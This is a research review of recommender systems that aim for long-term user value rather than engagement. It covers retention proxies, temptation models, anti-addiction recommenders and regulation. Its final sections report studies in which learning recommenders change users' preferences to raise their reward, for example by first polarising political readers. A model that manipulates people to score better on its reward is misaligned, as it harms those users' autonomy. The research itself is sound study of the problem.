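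The fall could come from the reward, the new architecture or both. But the reward doesn't encourage the model to try new videos, and the harm could take months to appear. People whose videos nobody sees may stop posting, leaving viewers with less to watch. A test on 1% of users cannot reveal this, because those videos can still reach the other 99%. The OneRec team calls the problem critical, and says its reward uses fixed rules to link short-term to long-term returns instead of letting the model optimise long-term value directly.

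### Why a good proxy goes bad

Optimising a proxy can stop it from predicting the long-term outcome. Suppose 60% of people who save a recipe return the next day, because they mean to cook it, compared with 30% of people who save nothing. The system then learns to show pictures that people save on a whim. Only 30% of the people who save these pictures return, and they would have returned anyway.

Saves have doubled, but returns have not changed. In the logs, 45% of users who save something still come back, compared with 30% of those who don't, so an engineer who checked would conclude that saves were still a good proxy for returns. This correlation averages over all saves, whereas the value of optimising for saves depends on whether the extra saves the system produces lead to more returns.

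Randomised experiments can detect this. A platform can check in its past tests whether the changes that increased saves also increased retention. It can also keep a random group of users whose ranking does not reward saves, and check every few months whether the other users return more often. This check has to run for long enough and cover each group of users separately, because an early average can be misleadingly good, as it was for Pinterest's uniform penalty.

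A platform then has to replace the proxies that fail. Pinterest's engineers warn that fixed proxies go out of date as people's interests change, and they rebuilt their data system so that testing a new reward takes about two days instead of three weeks. They also argue that their rewards stay aligned because they are based on recent behaviour. Using recent behaviour helps when tastes change, but it would not help with the recipe example, where all the whimsical saves are recent.

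Combining several proxies gives some protection, since the system would have to exploit all of them at once. But clicks, saves and viewing time can all rise when a feed becomes harder to leave, so adding more engagement measures does little to keep the system from exploiting temptation.

### Random videos as a source of evidence

*ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) increased retention at Kuaishou by changing the data the recommender learns from, without rewarding retention. Ordinary logs show how people respond to items the recommender already predicts they will like, so interests it never tests go undetected and the feed narrows.

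Kuaishou occasionally inserts a video chosen at random from its whole collection at a random place in the feed. One model learns from the ordinary logs and a second learns from the responses to these random videos. Because there are few random videos, the second model also uses what the first has learned, and training pulls it towards the first wherever the first predicts better. Kuaishou ranks videos by the second model's predictions. On a public set of music ratings, removing the pull towards the first model reduced accuracy on ordinary data from 0.654 to 0.629, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

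In a live test on 10% of traffic, seven-day retention rose by 0.029% (95% confidence interval 0.005% to 0.055%) and the number of daily users by 0.069% (0.01% to 0.13%). People engaged with slightly more categories of video, and the change in watch time was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues had found earlier that people with more varied interests stay longer, but the live test does not prove that variety caused the gains, since the new model may have made better predictions.

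The random videos also help with credit assignment. The system shows them to loyal and occasional users alike, so differences in what users do after watching them cannot come from the old recommender choosing who saw each video. But a random video is usually a poor match for the user, and one video has a tiny effect on next week's visits, so learning about retention directly would take an enormous number of random videos.

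### How personal the long-term reward is

All of these systems use information about the individual to make predictions, but they can still score everyone's outcomes by the same rule. The table shows where the reward itself differs between people.

| Approach | Does the reward differ between people? | Retention in live tests |
|---|---|---|
| Return time at JD.com | No | No live test |
| Comparisons of user histories | Yes, it uses each person's average activity | No live test |
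| User-author pairs at Kuaishou | No, although the system estimates a value for each pair | Weekly retention +0.021% |
| Later actions at Pinterest | Partly: the penalty differs by group, and new interests depend on the person's past | Weekly users +0.1% |
| Relative viewing time in OneRec-V2 | Yes, it uses each person's viewing history | Seven-day retention +0.069% and +0.034% |
| Random videos at Kuaishou | There is no long-term reward | Seven-day retention +0.029% |

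The gains in the last column can't be ranked because the studies used different measures and compared their systems with different baselines. The gains are also small in absolute terms. Li and colleagues write that a retention gain like theirs reflects millions of additional active users, but Kuaishou has about 400 million daily users, and 0.021% of that is 84,000.

Comparing users with their own past behaviour stops heavy users from dominating the reward, but it makes that behaviour the standard. If someone watches until two every morning against their own wishes, OneRec-V2 still treats the videos they watch longest as successes. None of the systems adjusts its reward for a person's present bias, outside option or stated plans. Pinterest comes closest to accounting for differences in how people respond, but its two groups are based on how people use the app, not on what they want from it.

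Nearly all the reported results measure engagement, retention or revenue. The fall in hidden and reported pins at Pinterest suggests that people saw fewer things they disliked, but nobody asked users in these tests whether the change had made them better off. The evidence shows that platforms can train on slower outcomes than clicks and bring slightly more people back, but not that lasting value increased.

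The algorithms can also learn from outcomes other than retention. Xue and colleagues needed only 20,000 comparisons, and a large platform could collect that many by showing users a summary of two recent weeks and asking which they would rather repeat. Users would answer less consistently than a script, so the model would probably need more comparisons, and people who find the question uncomfortable might not reply. But the person whose viewing had grown to three hours a night could choose the earlier week, and the reward model would learn to give less credit to the videos that came between.

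## Recommending with restraint

Even if a system could identify the items people value on reflection, it would still have to get people to choose them. *Recommendation and Temptation*, by Md Sanzeed Anwar, Paramveer Dhillon and Grant Schoenebeck, gives an example from when Netflix posted DVDs. One of the three ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, and sent it back unwatched four months later. They eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

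A recommender that tries to raise lasting value can therefore fail by showing only worthy items, since the user may ignore them and do something worse. It can also fail by showing tempting items that the user may choose over something better.

### Value, temptation and the outside option

Anwar and colleagues give each item two scores for each user: u for lasting value, which they call enrichment, and v for temptation. The user takes the option with the highest choice score:

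choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is how much lasting value counts in this person's choices. The outside option has its own u and v, which the person weighs in the same way. The system's objective is the total lasting value of whatever the user does, on or off the platform.

The table uses invented scores for a user with a λ of 0.4.

| Option | Lasting value (u) | Temptation (v) | Choice score |
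|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Good drama series | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Gossip clip | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |
| Outside option: idle scrolling elsewhere | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Outside option: studying for an exam | 9 | 3 | 5.4 |

Suppose the user would otherwise be scrolling idly. If the system recommends only the documentary, the user scrolls anyway and gains 1. If it recommends only the series, the user watches it and gains 6, and if it recommends only the clip, the user watches that and gains 2. The series is therefore the best single recommendation. If the system then adds the clip, the user picks the clip over the series and the gain falls from 6 to 2. An extra recommendation can thus do harm, whereas in the usual theory it cannot, because the user can ignore it. The harm has no upper limit, since the user will choose even a very bad item if it is tempting enough.

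Now suppose the user would otherwise be studying, which is worth 9. The series and the clip would both pull the user away from it, but the documentary and an empty page would not. The system therefore does best to recommend something the user will turn down, or nothing. Anwar and colleagues suggest an informational video about large language models, which would probably send the user back to studying. For someone who would otherwise be gambling online, they suggest the popular science show *MythBusters*, which is tempting enough to compete with gambling.

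Users with different weights need different recommendations even if they would score every item identically. For a user with a λ of 0.6, the documentary scores 5.6 and scrolling 3.8, so the system can recommend the documentary and the user gains 8. Studying scores 6.6 for this user, more than anything on the platform. The documentary starts to beat scrolling at a λ of about 0.46, and the series stops distracting the user from studying above 0.5.

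The platform usually doesn't know what the user would otherwise be doing. Suppose the user with a λ of 0.4 would otherwise study with probability q and scroll with probability 1 − q. Recommending the documentary then brings 9q + (1 − q) on average, while the series brings 6 in either case, so the documentary is the better choice when q exceeds 0.625.

### Why one step ahead is enough in this model

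Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is "locally greedy". In each round, the platform should recommend the item with the highest expected lasting value for that round alone, counting what the user gains from an outside option if they turn the item down. The proof assumes that the platform knows every score and weight, and how likely each outside option is, though not which one the user has at that moment.

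The user always takes the option with the highest choice score, so a list of recommendations has the same effect as its most appealing item alone. The problem is therefore to choose the order in which to offer single items, each of which the user can consume only once. With one round left, the greedy choice is best by definition. If it is also best for any ten rounds, then the best plan for eleven must be greedy from the second round on. If the first item in that plan is one that the greedy policy would have offered later, moving it to its place in the greedy order does not change the chance that the user takes each item. If the greedy policy would have run out of rounds before reaching the item, replacing it with a higher-ranked one cannot lower the total. The same reasoning extends the result to any number of rounds.

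This is consistent with the case for planning ahead. Order doesn't matter in this model because the only thing that carries over from one round to the next is which items the user has used up. A plain introductory video can't make a better one worth watching, a habit can't form, and a disappointed user can't leave for good. The theorem doesn't apply where any of those things happens.

Using the rule to build a list also takes care. Compared with idle scrolling, the documentary adds a value of 1, the series 6 and the clip 2. A system that showed the top two would include the clip, and the user would choose it. A designer who wants a longer list has to leave out any item that is more appealing but less valuable than the intended one. Anwar and colleagues add that the model suits services such as YouTube and Netflix, where people pick what to watch, better than feeds such as X or Instagram,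 where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

### Estimating the two scores

A platform observes neither u nor v. The estimator in *Recommendation and Temptation* uses the assumption that people give lasting value more weight when they rate an item than when they choose it, because rating is more deliberate. Suppose the user above has a weight of 0.75 when rating. The documentary then gets a rating score of 6.5, the series 6.0 and the clip 3.75, which reverses the order of the choice scores. If the platform knew both weights and both scores for the clip, it could solve two equations:

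0.4u + 0.6v = 6.2

0.75u + 0.25v = 3.75

The solution is u = 2 and v = 9. In practice, choices reveal only which option scored highest, and the weights are unknown too, so the estimator has to fit everything together:

1. It describes each user and each item with two short lists of numbers, one for lasting value and one for temptation. Multiplying a user's list by an item's, number by number, and adding up the results gives u or v. The first number in every user's list is 1, so part of each item's score is the same for everyone.
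2. It predicts each rating and adds a penalty equal to the squared error.
3. It predicts each choice and adds a penalty whenever an option the user passed over has a higher estimated score than the one they took. (The printed formula has the sign of this penalty the wrong way round, presumably by mistake.)
4. It assumes that the choice scores of outside options follow a bell curve, and estimates the curve's mean and spread. The platform needs to know that the user went elsewhere, but not where.
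5. It adjusts all these numbers to make a weighted sum of the penalties as small as possible.

The platform also needs the average lasting value of the user's outside options, which Anwar and colleagues propose to get from brief surveys. The system then ranks items by

expected value = P × u + (1 − P) × average value of outside options,

where P is the chance that the item's choice score beats the outside option's. Suppose outside options have an average choice score of 5.2, with a standard deviation of 1, and an average lasting value of 4. The user would take the documentary 21% of the time, the series 79% and the clip 84%. Their expected values are 4.8, 5.6 and 2.3, so the series wins. If the survey had put the average at 7 instead, the values would be 7.2, 6.2 and 2.8, and the documentary would win. The switch comes at about 5.3, so a modest error in the survey can reverse the recommendation.

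A single average also doesn't distinguish a Tuesday before an exam from an idle Saturday. And the formula assumes that an outside option's lasting value is unrelated to its choice score, even though the score includes lasting value. This can hold only if more valuable alternatives are less tempting by just enough to offset their extra value in the score.

The data may not determine the weights either. If the user's ratings reflected lasting value alone, the clip's rating score of 3.75 would be its u, and a v of about 7.8 would produce the same choice score of 6.2. One user's ratings and choices for one item fit both explanations. The estimator uses patterns across many users and items to distinguish them. Anwar and colleagues support it with simulations but do not prove that these patterns are enough.

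### Simulated viewers and real film ratings

The simulations had 1,000 users, 250 items and 100 outside options. Most users had a λ near 0.25 when choosing and 0.75 when rating. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each algorithm ran for 50 rounds, showing 15 items at a time. The greedy algorithm gave users more lasting value than ranking by value, temptation, ratings or clicks alone, even when it had to estimate the scores from data.

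Which of the simpler methods worked better depended on the outside options. When these were more tempting and less valuable than the platform's items, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings or by lasting value, because it kept people away from something worse. When the platform was more tempting, ranking by clicks kept people from better things to do. So a designer can't tell whether an engaging feed is harmful without knowing what people would do instead.

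The second test used MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. It has no record of which films users were offered, so Anwar and colleagues reconstructed the choices. They sampled users and films, took 25 ratings from each user in date order, and treated each rating as one round of viewing. They filled in the recommendations that an ordinary ratings-based system would have made at the time. If a user rated a film that was not in the sample, they counted it as an outside option. They assumed that MovieLens ratings reflect only lasting value.

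They then fitted the model, treated the fitted scores as true, and simulated 50 rounds of viewing. The greedy algorithm again beat recommendations based on ratings and on clicks. But the test assumed that the model was right and its scores were known, and the theorem guarantees that the greedy policy is best under those conditions. The result is therefore little evidence about whether the estimated temptation is real. Someone might have rated a film because a friend lent it to them, and the method could count this as evidence that the film was tempting.

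Collecting real choices would also have a drawback, because a platform learns tastes by showing a wide range of items, and a wide range is more likely to include something tempting that crowds out the rest. Anwar and colleagues point out this conflict but do not resolve it.

### A user who plans and a user who repeats

The temptation model has no memory, so it cannot represent someone who is gradually getting hooked. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates that process and a recommender designed to interrupt it.

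They use a two-player Markov game, which extends the Markov decision process to two decision-makers, here the user and the recommender, with separate actions and rewards. The game is general-sum, so one player's gain need not be the other's loss.

The simulated user mixes the stored values of model-free control with the planned values of model-based control:

combined value = β × planned value + (1 − β) × stored value

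This β is a planning weight and has nothing to do with the β of present bias. Take someone in bed who can open an app or go to sleep, with invented values:

| | Stored value | Planned value | Combined, β = 0.3 | Combined, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the app | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Go to sleep | 3 | 7 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

The person opens the app when β is 0.3 and sleeps when it is 0.7, and the choice flips at 0.5. In both cases, the person experiences the app the same way and foresees the same tired morning. If the recommender reliably kept visits short, the planned value of opening the app might rise from 2 to 6, and the choice would flip at about 0.83 instead. More people would then open the app at night, but only for a few minutes, so a design that discourages long sessions could keep its users.

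In the simulated world, users move between healthy states, neutral states, short and long use of the app, and the after-effects of overuse. They can also be in balanced states, which allow short visits with little downside. At each step, a user can pursue a healthy goal, wait, or go to the app. A short visit can turn into a long one, for example with 50% probability. The recommender acts only while the user is in the app, so it cannot learn from users who stay away.

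### One module to draw people in, another to let them go

Livella and colleagues build the recommender from two modules with opposite rewards. The "PutIn" module receives +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user rejects it, while the "PutOut" module receives +1 when the user avoids content and −1 when use becomes prolonged. Each module is a multi-armed bandit, a simple learner that estimates each option's reward and updates the estimate using the prediction error.

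The balance between the modules depends on their learning rates. A fast PutIn module can find gripping content long before a slow PutOut module finds what helps people stop. In the paired version, feedback to one module can update both. For instance, if a user turns down an item, PutIn can learn to avoid it while PutOut learns to use it to end a session.

The researchers varied the planning weight, PutIn's learning rate and the type of user. There were three types: users for whom most content was addictive, users for whom most was not, and users with a mixture. For each combination, they ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps, then classified behaviour in blocks of 200 steps. "Addicted" users chose states with short-term rewards too often, "healthy" users followed the best long-term policy, and "balanced" users alternated between the app and healthy activities. Blocks with no dominant strategy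 counted as "uncertain".

| Recommender | What happened to simulated users |
|---|---|
| Two engagement-seeking modules | Users for whom most content was addictive mostly became addicted. Those for whom most was not gradually left the platform. Few were balanced. |
| PutIn and PutOut, trained separately | Addiction fell and balanced use rose, but over time many users left altogether. A slower PutIn made balanced use more stable. |
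| PutIn and PutOut, trained together | Addiction fell substantially for all types of user, and balanced use was more stable. |

The paired design still worked when Livella and colleagues increased the number of content options from 4 to 16, although some addiction persisted under difficult conditions. They say it reduced addiction without sacrificing engagement, but their paper gives no percentages for either, and they compared it with a deliberately aggressive system.

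They treat the users who left altogether as a problem for the platform's sustainability. But leaving may have been good for those users, since the healthy states in the simulation are better in the long run. The temptation model accounts for this better because it includes the value of what people do after they leave. PutOut applies one rule to everyone, so it would discourage a long session even for someone who is ill in bed and has nothing better to do. A combined system would need the temptation model's outside options and PutOut's habits. The greedy theorem would then no longer hold, because today's recommendation would affect how the user behaves tomorrow.

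Some evidence counts against the simulated account of addiction. If stored values drive compulsive use, people who feel addicted should keep working for the app even after it becomes less enjoyable. Gunschera and colleagues tested this by turning TikTok grey and removing its sound. Participants liked this version much less, by about one standard deviation, but on average their general readiness to work for time on it did not change, which looks like the effect of stored values. Yet those who felt addicted were, if anything, more responsive to the change than the others. In an exploratory analysis, the data were about nine times as likely if the groups did not differ as if self-described addicts were less responsive. So the mechanism that creates addicts in the simulation did not distinguish the people who said they were addicted.

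It would also be hard to measure a real person's planning weight. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a study of alcohol use disorder, discusses the laboratory task researchers often use for this. People who misunderstand the task's instructions can appear to act on stored values, and in some conditions simulated players that cannot plan appear to plan.

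### Rewarding a better mood

Restraint can also depend on how the user seems to feel. Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, propose a system that normally ranks videos by predicted engagement. After three or more days in a row of mostly negative or neutral mood, it switches to a reinforcement learning policy with this reward:

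reward = engagement + a × mood bonus + b × improvement in features linked to mood

The mood bonus is 1 if the user moves from a negative mood to a neutral or positive one, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm for finding cause and effect in data picks the features in the last term.

In a simulation of 1,000 users over 30 days, the average number of days in a negative mood fell from 5.22 to 2.14, while engagement fell by only 2.25%. But mood was inferred from patterns of use. Steady viewing with a lot of interaction counted as happy, and a lot of scrolling with little watching counted as stressed. A system that gets people to watch and interact more will therefore make them "happy" by definition, including those who can't stop watching. More viewing time was also among the supposed causes of both happiness and stress the next day.

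The gains may not come from the emotional part of the reward. When Jain and colleagues switched it off in a separate comparison, negative days rose only from 14.98 to 15.45, and recovery took slightly less time (7.74 days instead of 7.82). They do not explain why the full system had about 15 negative days in this comparison and about 2 in the main one.

### An experiment with people

All three designs, and the re-ranking for variety that Xu and colleagues tried in AddictSim, have so far been tested only on simulated users. The closest experiment on people is older and simpler. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They trained models to predict both answers from a person's reactions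 to other articles.

Another 6,488 people reacted to 42 articles and received a recommendation from the remaining ten. The researchers randomly assigned them to get the article they would actually want most, the one they would ideally want most, or a random one. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the first two methods picked different articles. The figures below the first row are average answers on a seven-point scale.

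| | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The ideal-preference system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference system was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal. On average, people enjoyed the ideal-preference system's articles less but felt better off for having read them, which supports the distinction between temptation and lasting value.

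The experiment cannot show how restraint affects the way people spend their time. Everyone had to read the recommended article in the end, including those who had chosen not to. On a real service, those people would have gone elsewhere, and whether that was good for them would depend on where they went. The alternative in the experiment was a random article from the same ten, so nobody could leave to study or scroll through another app. Each person also got only one recommendation, so the difference in willingness to return is based on what people said they would do.

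The experiment also compared only the two extremes, which in the first table are the documentary and the clip. The temptation model predicts that something like the series, which is good enough to be worth watching and tempting enough to be chosen, would often leave people better off than either. A platform could test this by adding a third group to the experiment.

The model also gives each person one fixed λ. If a student's λ falls from 0.6 in the afternoon to 0.4 at midnight, the series is harmless in the afternoon but pulls them away from their books at night. None of these studies measured whether λ shifts in this way.

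A live recommender would also keep learning while recommending with restraint. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, argues that most research on such interventions has overlooked how the algorithm adapts. An intervention can supply new, informative data about what users like, which lets the system correct its mistakes and match content to people better in the long run. If the system still maximises engagement, an intervention that reduces use at first could eventually make the feed harder to leave.

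### Who would pay for restraint

A platform funded by advertising loses money whenever the best recommendation is one the user turns down, because a student who goes back to studying sees no adverts. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, recommending by ideal preference reduced clicks by 23% but raised by 19% the monthly price people said they would pay, though nobody had to pay it. A firm that earns money per click would lose from the change, while one that sells subscriptions might gain if people really paid what they said.

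Adverts brought in 98% of Facebook's revenue in 2017–2019 and about 85% of YouTube's in 2020, according to figures cited in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's theoretical model, users are worse off under advertising than under subscription. Adverts lead naive users to overestimate products and buy too much, and the extra demand raises prices for everyone else. The harm is greater when a platform can sort naive and sophisticated users into different plans. The model is about adverts rather than tempting videos, but restraint could produce a similar split. If a platform sold a calmer feed as a paid extra, the buyers would mostly be people who foresee their own lapses, and people who don't would stay on the free feed.

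Economists disagree about whether more competition would help. An article in ProMarket (2025), an online publication about competition policy, blames the dominance of a few ad-funded firms for the slow spread of better feed designs. *Addictive Platforms* models platforms that can make their services worse to use but harder to put down. When attention is scarce, more competition makes these platforms more addictive, because each can gain by taking users' time from the others. Letting platforms charge for the service can reduce addictiveness, as can limiting use.

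The study of phone limits by Allcott and colleagues gives some reason to take this seriously, since about half the time people saved went to other phone apps. If one feed holds back while its rivals do not, a rival feed becomes the tempting outside option. Under the temptation model, the first platform should then become more tempting itself, to keep users from something worse. Any company can claim that its competitors are worse. The system decides whether to let people go based on the average value of outside options, and a company that earns money from attention has a reason to underestimate that average.

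Some users expect restraint to benefit platforms by increasing users' trust. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, one young adult thought they would trust a platform more if it followed their stated values, and others saw a way to align profit with users' needs. But participants also expected platforms to need an incentive to look beyond immediate engagement.

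Regulators could supply one. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design, including its infinite scroll, breaks the EU's Digital Services Act by pushing people into an "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that a fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in turnover in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them.

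In November, the European Commission objected to the recommender itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed responds to someone's interest in a subject by showing more and more of it. The Commission is concerned about videos on sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) quotes an official as saying the investigation was "addressing a business model" built on engagement. Officials believed it was the first enforcement action of its kind anywhere. The findings are not final, and TikTok can still respond to the evidence. Even if they stand, a platform might satisfy the Commission by limiting how many such videos it shows in a row, without estimating lasting value for any user or letting the student go back to work.

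## Keeping the system from changing users to suit its reward

The Commission's complaint about rabbit holes concerns feeds that amplify interests users already have, but a feed can also create new ones. If what people see today affects what they like tomorrow, a system that plans ahead can raise its later rewards by making its users easier to please, whether or not they would have wanted to change.

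### One user, two sets of preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the incentive to change users with the example of Bob. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Doing nothing has a value of 0. Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories, so he values the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further one at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original views.

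A learner that considers only one step compares −100 for showing Bob conspiracy theories with 0 for not showing them, so it doesn't show them. Over two steps, the loss and the gain cancel out. Over ten steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time gives a total reward of −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. Over infinitely many steps with discount factor γ, the total is −100 + 100γ ÷ (1 − γ), which is positive whenever γ is above 0.5.

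The score of 800 mixes Bob's judgements from before and after his preferences changed. Bob would score the same ten steps at −1,000 by his original preferences and at +1,000 by his new ones. A recommender trained on engagement gets the same kind of mixed score, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time of the click.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for users who can change once but not change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, the best policy over a long enough horizon is to change the user, however much reward is lost at first. The theorem applies to good changes too. For example, Bob's numbers would equally fit a child who hates the first piano lesson and loves the rest.

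A longer horizon can also remove an incentive to change users. In another of their examples, clickbait gets more engagement now but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. A one-step system always shows clickbait, while a system that plans further ahead avoids it. So a designer can't eliminate the problem by choosing the right γ.

### Predicting shifts and penalising them

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to predict, before deployment, how a recommender would change its users' preferences, and to train it to change them less. They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew.

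The simulation represents each user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle. The closer an item's direction is to the user's, the more engagement it gets. Users drift towards preferences that the items they expect to see will satisfy. They all start near 130 degrees. Around 270 degrees, their choices become much less random, so a recommender can get more reward by moving them there.

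The method starts from ordinary logs, in this case 10,000 records of ten steps each, collected under a mixture of older policies. A neural network learns to predict each user's next choice from what they saw and chose before. It must first estimate the user's current preferences, then apply an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices, so learning to predict choices also teaches it how preferences change. The estimates remained reasonably accurate when the assumed rule was somewhat wrong.

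To test a new policy, the researchers let it recommend to the network instead of to people. The network produces a choice, they add it to the user's history, and the process repeats. This forecasts the user's preferences under a policy that no user has encountered.

Carroll and colleagues compare a forecast change in preferences with changes they consider fairly safe, because the forecast alone doesn't show whether the change is bad. One of these "safe shifts" keeps the user's initial preferences fixed, and the other lets them change as they would if the user saw random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. The penalised system maximises the sum of each chosen item's engagement value under three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones and those they would have after random recommendations.

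Suppose a feed has taught someone who used to enjoy cookery to enjoy celebrity quarrels (the numbers are invented).

| | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel video | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Cookery video | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

With the penalty, the system shows the cookery instead of the quarrel that an ordinary system would show. Over a long horizon, the penalty also reduces the system's reward for getting the user to like quarrels.

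The next table gives the experiment's totals for systems that learned by interacting directly with the simulated users.

| Total value of the chosen items under | One-step, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | One-step, penalty | Long-horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
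| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement, but users would have assigned its items a slightly negative value under their original preferences. It drove nearly all users to the same narrow range of preferences. The one-step system pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly. Adding the penalty raised the long-horizon system's sum from 6.33 to 16.05 and reduced engagement under current preferences by about 30%.

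The sum combines the evaluations of three versions of the user, two of them hypothetical, so it measures neither engagement nor welfare. Because the penalised system was trained to maximise this sum, a higher value shows that the training worked but doesn't show that users were better off. The penalised system also chose items that fitted users' original preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so to some extent it was serving preferences they no longer held.

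A real platform couldn't observe users' true preferences, so it would have to train on users simulated by the network. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the true sums were 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it, while the network's estimates were 7.17 and 15.15. The estimates ranked the two policies correctly but were far too high for the harmful one, trained without the penalty, perhaps because it moved users into states the logs rarely covered. A platform relying on these estimates could therefore underestimate the harm.

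The researchers deliberately built a world in which changing users would increase the system's reward, and they acknowledge that this isn't true of every real setting. "Preferences" here also means whatever drives the next choice, including temptation. If a user is already hooked on gossip when they arrive, gossip is one of their initial preferences, and the penalty would help preserve it.

### User tampering

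A recommender system may change users as a side effect, or because it has learned to do so to increase its reward. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines the second case using a causal diagram. One path in the diagram runs from a recommendation to the user's response and then to the reward, as designers intend. Another runs from a recommendation to the user's opinions, then to later responses and rewards. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can get more reward through the second path. The system "exploits" it if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on what people want.

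In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the other two kinds. Each article from the opposing side raises the chance that users will click articles from their own side, up to 75%. They based this rule on studies in which seeing many of the other side's posts made people more partisan.

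Showing this user only left-wing articles brings 12 clicks on average. Suppose that eight right-wing articles were enough to reach the limit. They would bring 0.8 clicks, and the 22 left-wing articles that followed would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3. The first eight articles lose 2.4 clicks compared with showing left-wing ones, and each later article gains 0.35, so the plan comes out ahead only after seven more. A system that looked ahead only 10 articles would not choose this plan.

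The recommender learned a plan of this kind. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's political side. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing content in the second quarter and left-wing content in the second half, and did the reverse for right-wing users. It did not apply the plan to centrists because it could not polarise them. The pattern also appeared with four kinds of user that were not in the training data.

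A crude alternative, which recommended ten articles at random and then stuck to whichever source had done best, earned about as much reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their learner repeatedly arrived at the manipulative policy although a safer one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that forbidding the manipulation would have reduced reward only slightly here. But the alternative's random phase included a few articles from the opposing side, so part of its reward came from polarising users by accident.

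### How preferences move

Both simulations depend on their rules for how users change. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that such rules should come from psychology experiments. They criticize Carroll and colleagues (2022) for borrowing an economic theory of preferences without discussing whether it applies to recommendations. Their own models instead turn three known psychological effects into formulas.

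Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar:

new preference = old preference + rate × (item − old preference)

If someone's interest in sport is 0.2 and each sports video closes a tenth of the gap between their interest and 1, their interest rises to 0.28 after one video and 0.35 after two. In an experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, people saw pictures of made-up products in different proportions. Each further exposure raised their rating of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

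In hedonic adaptation, users return to a personal baseline whatever the feed shows. The formula therefore uses the baseline in place of the item. In one study, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into the song.

In operant conditioning, people move towards items that turned out better than they expected and away from those that turned out worse. In the simulations, a recommender that always picks the user's favourite produces a cycle. Interest in an item grows, expectations rise until the item disappoints, and interest collapses before growing again in another item. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles, which may mean that their formula is wrong.

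A system's incentive to change users depends on whether mere exposure or adaptation is the stronger effect. If mere exposure is the only effect, the system can lead a user to almost any taste by repetition, but it can't shift anyone's preferences if adaptation is the only effect, so a penalty for shifting them would be unnecessary. People probably differ in the rates of these effects, as they do in learning rates, and a system rewarded over a long horizon would gain most from influencing the users whose tastes change most easily.

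A platform that tracks only engagement and variety can mistake manipulation of its users' tastes for an improvement. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's tastes have just moved. It did worse than a standard method when preferences were fixed, but when mere exposure changed them, it beat the standard method on both engagement and variety because it kept pushing users round the whole range of tastes. None of the three formulas has yet been fitted to data from a real recommender, so it is unclear how common such cases are.

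### The case for short-sighted systems

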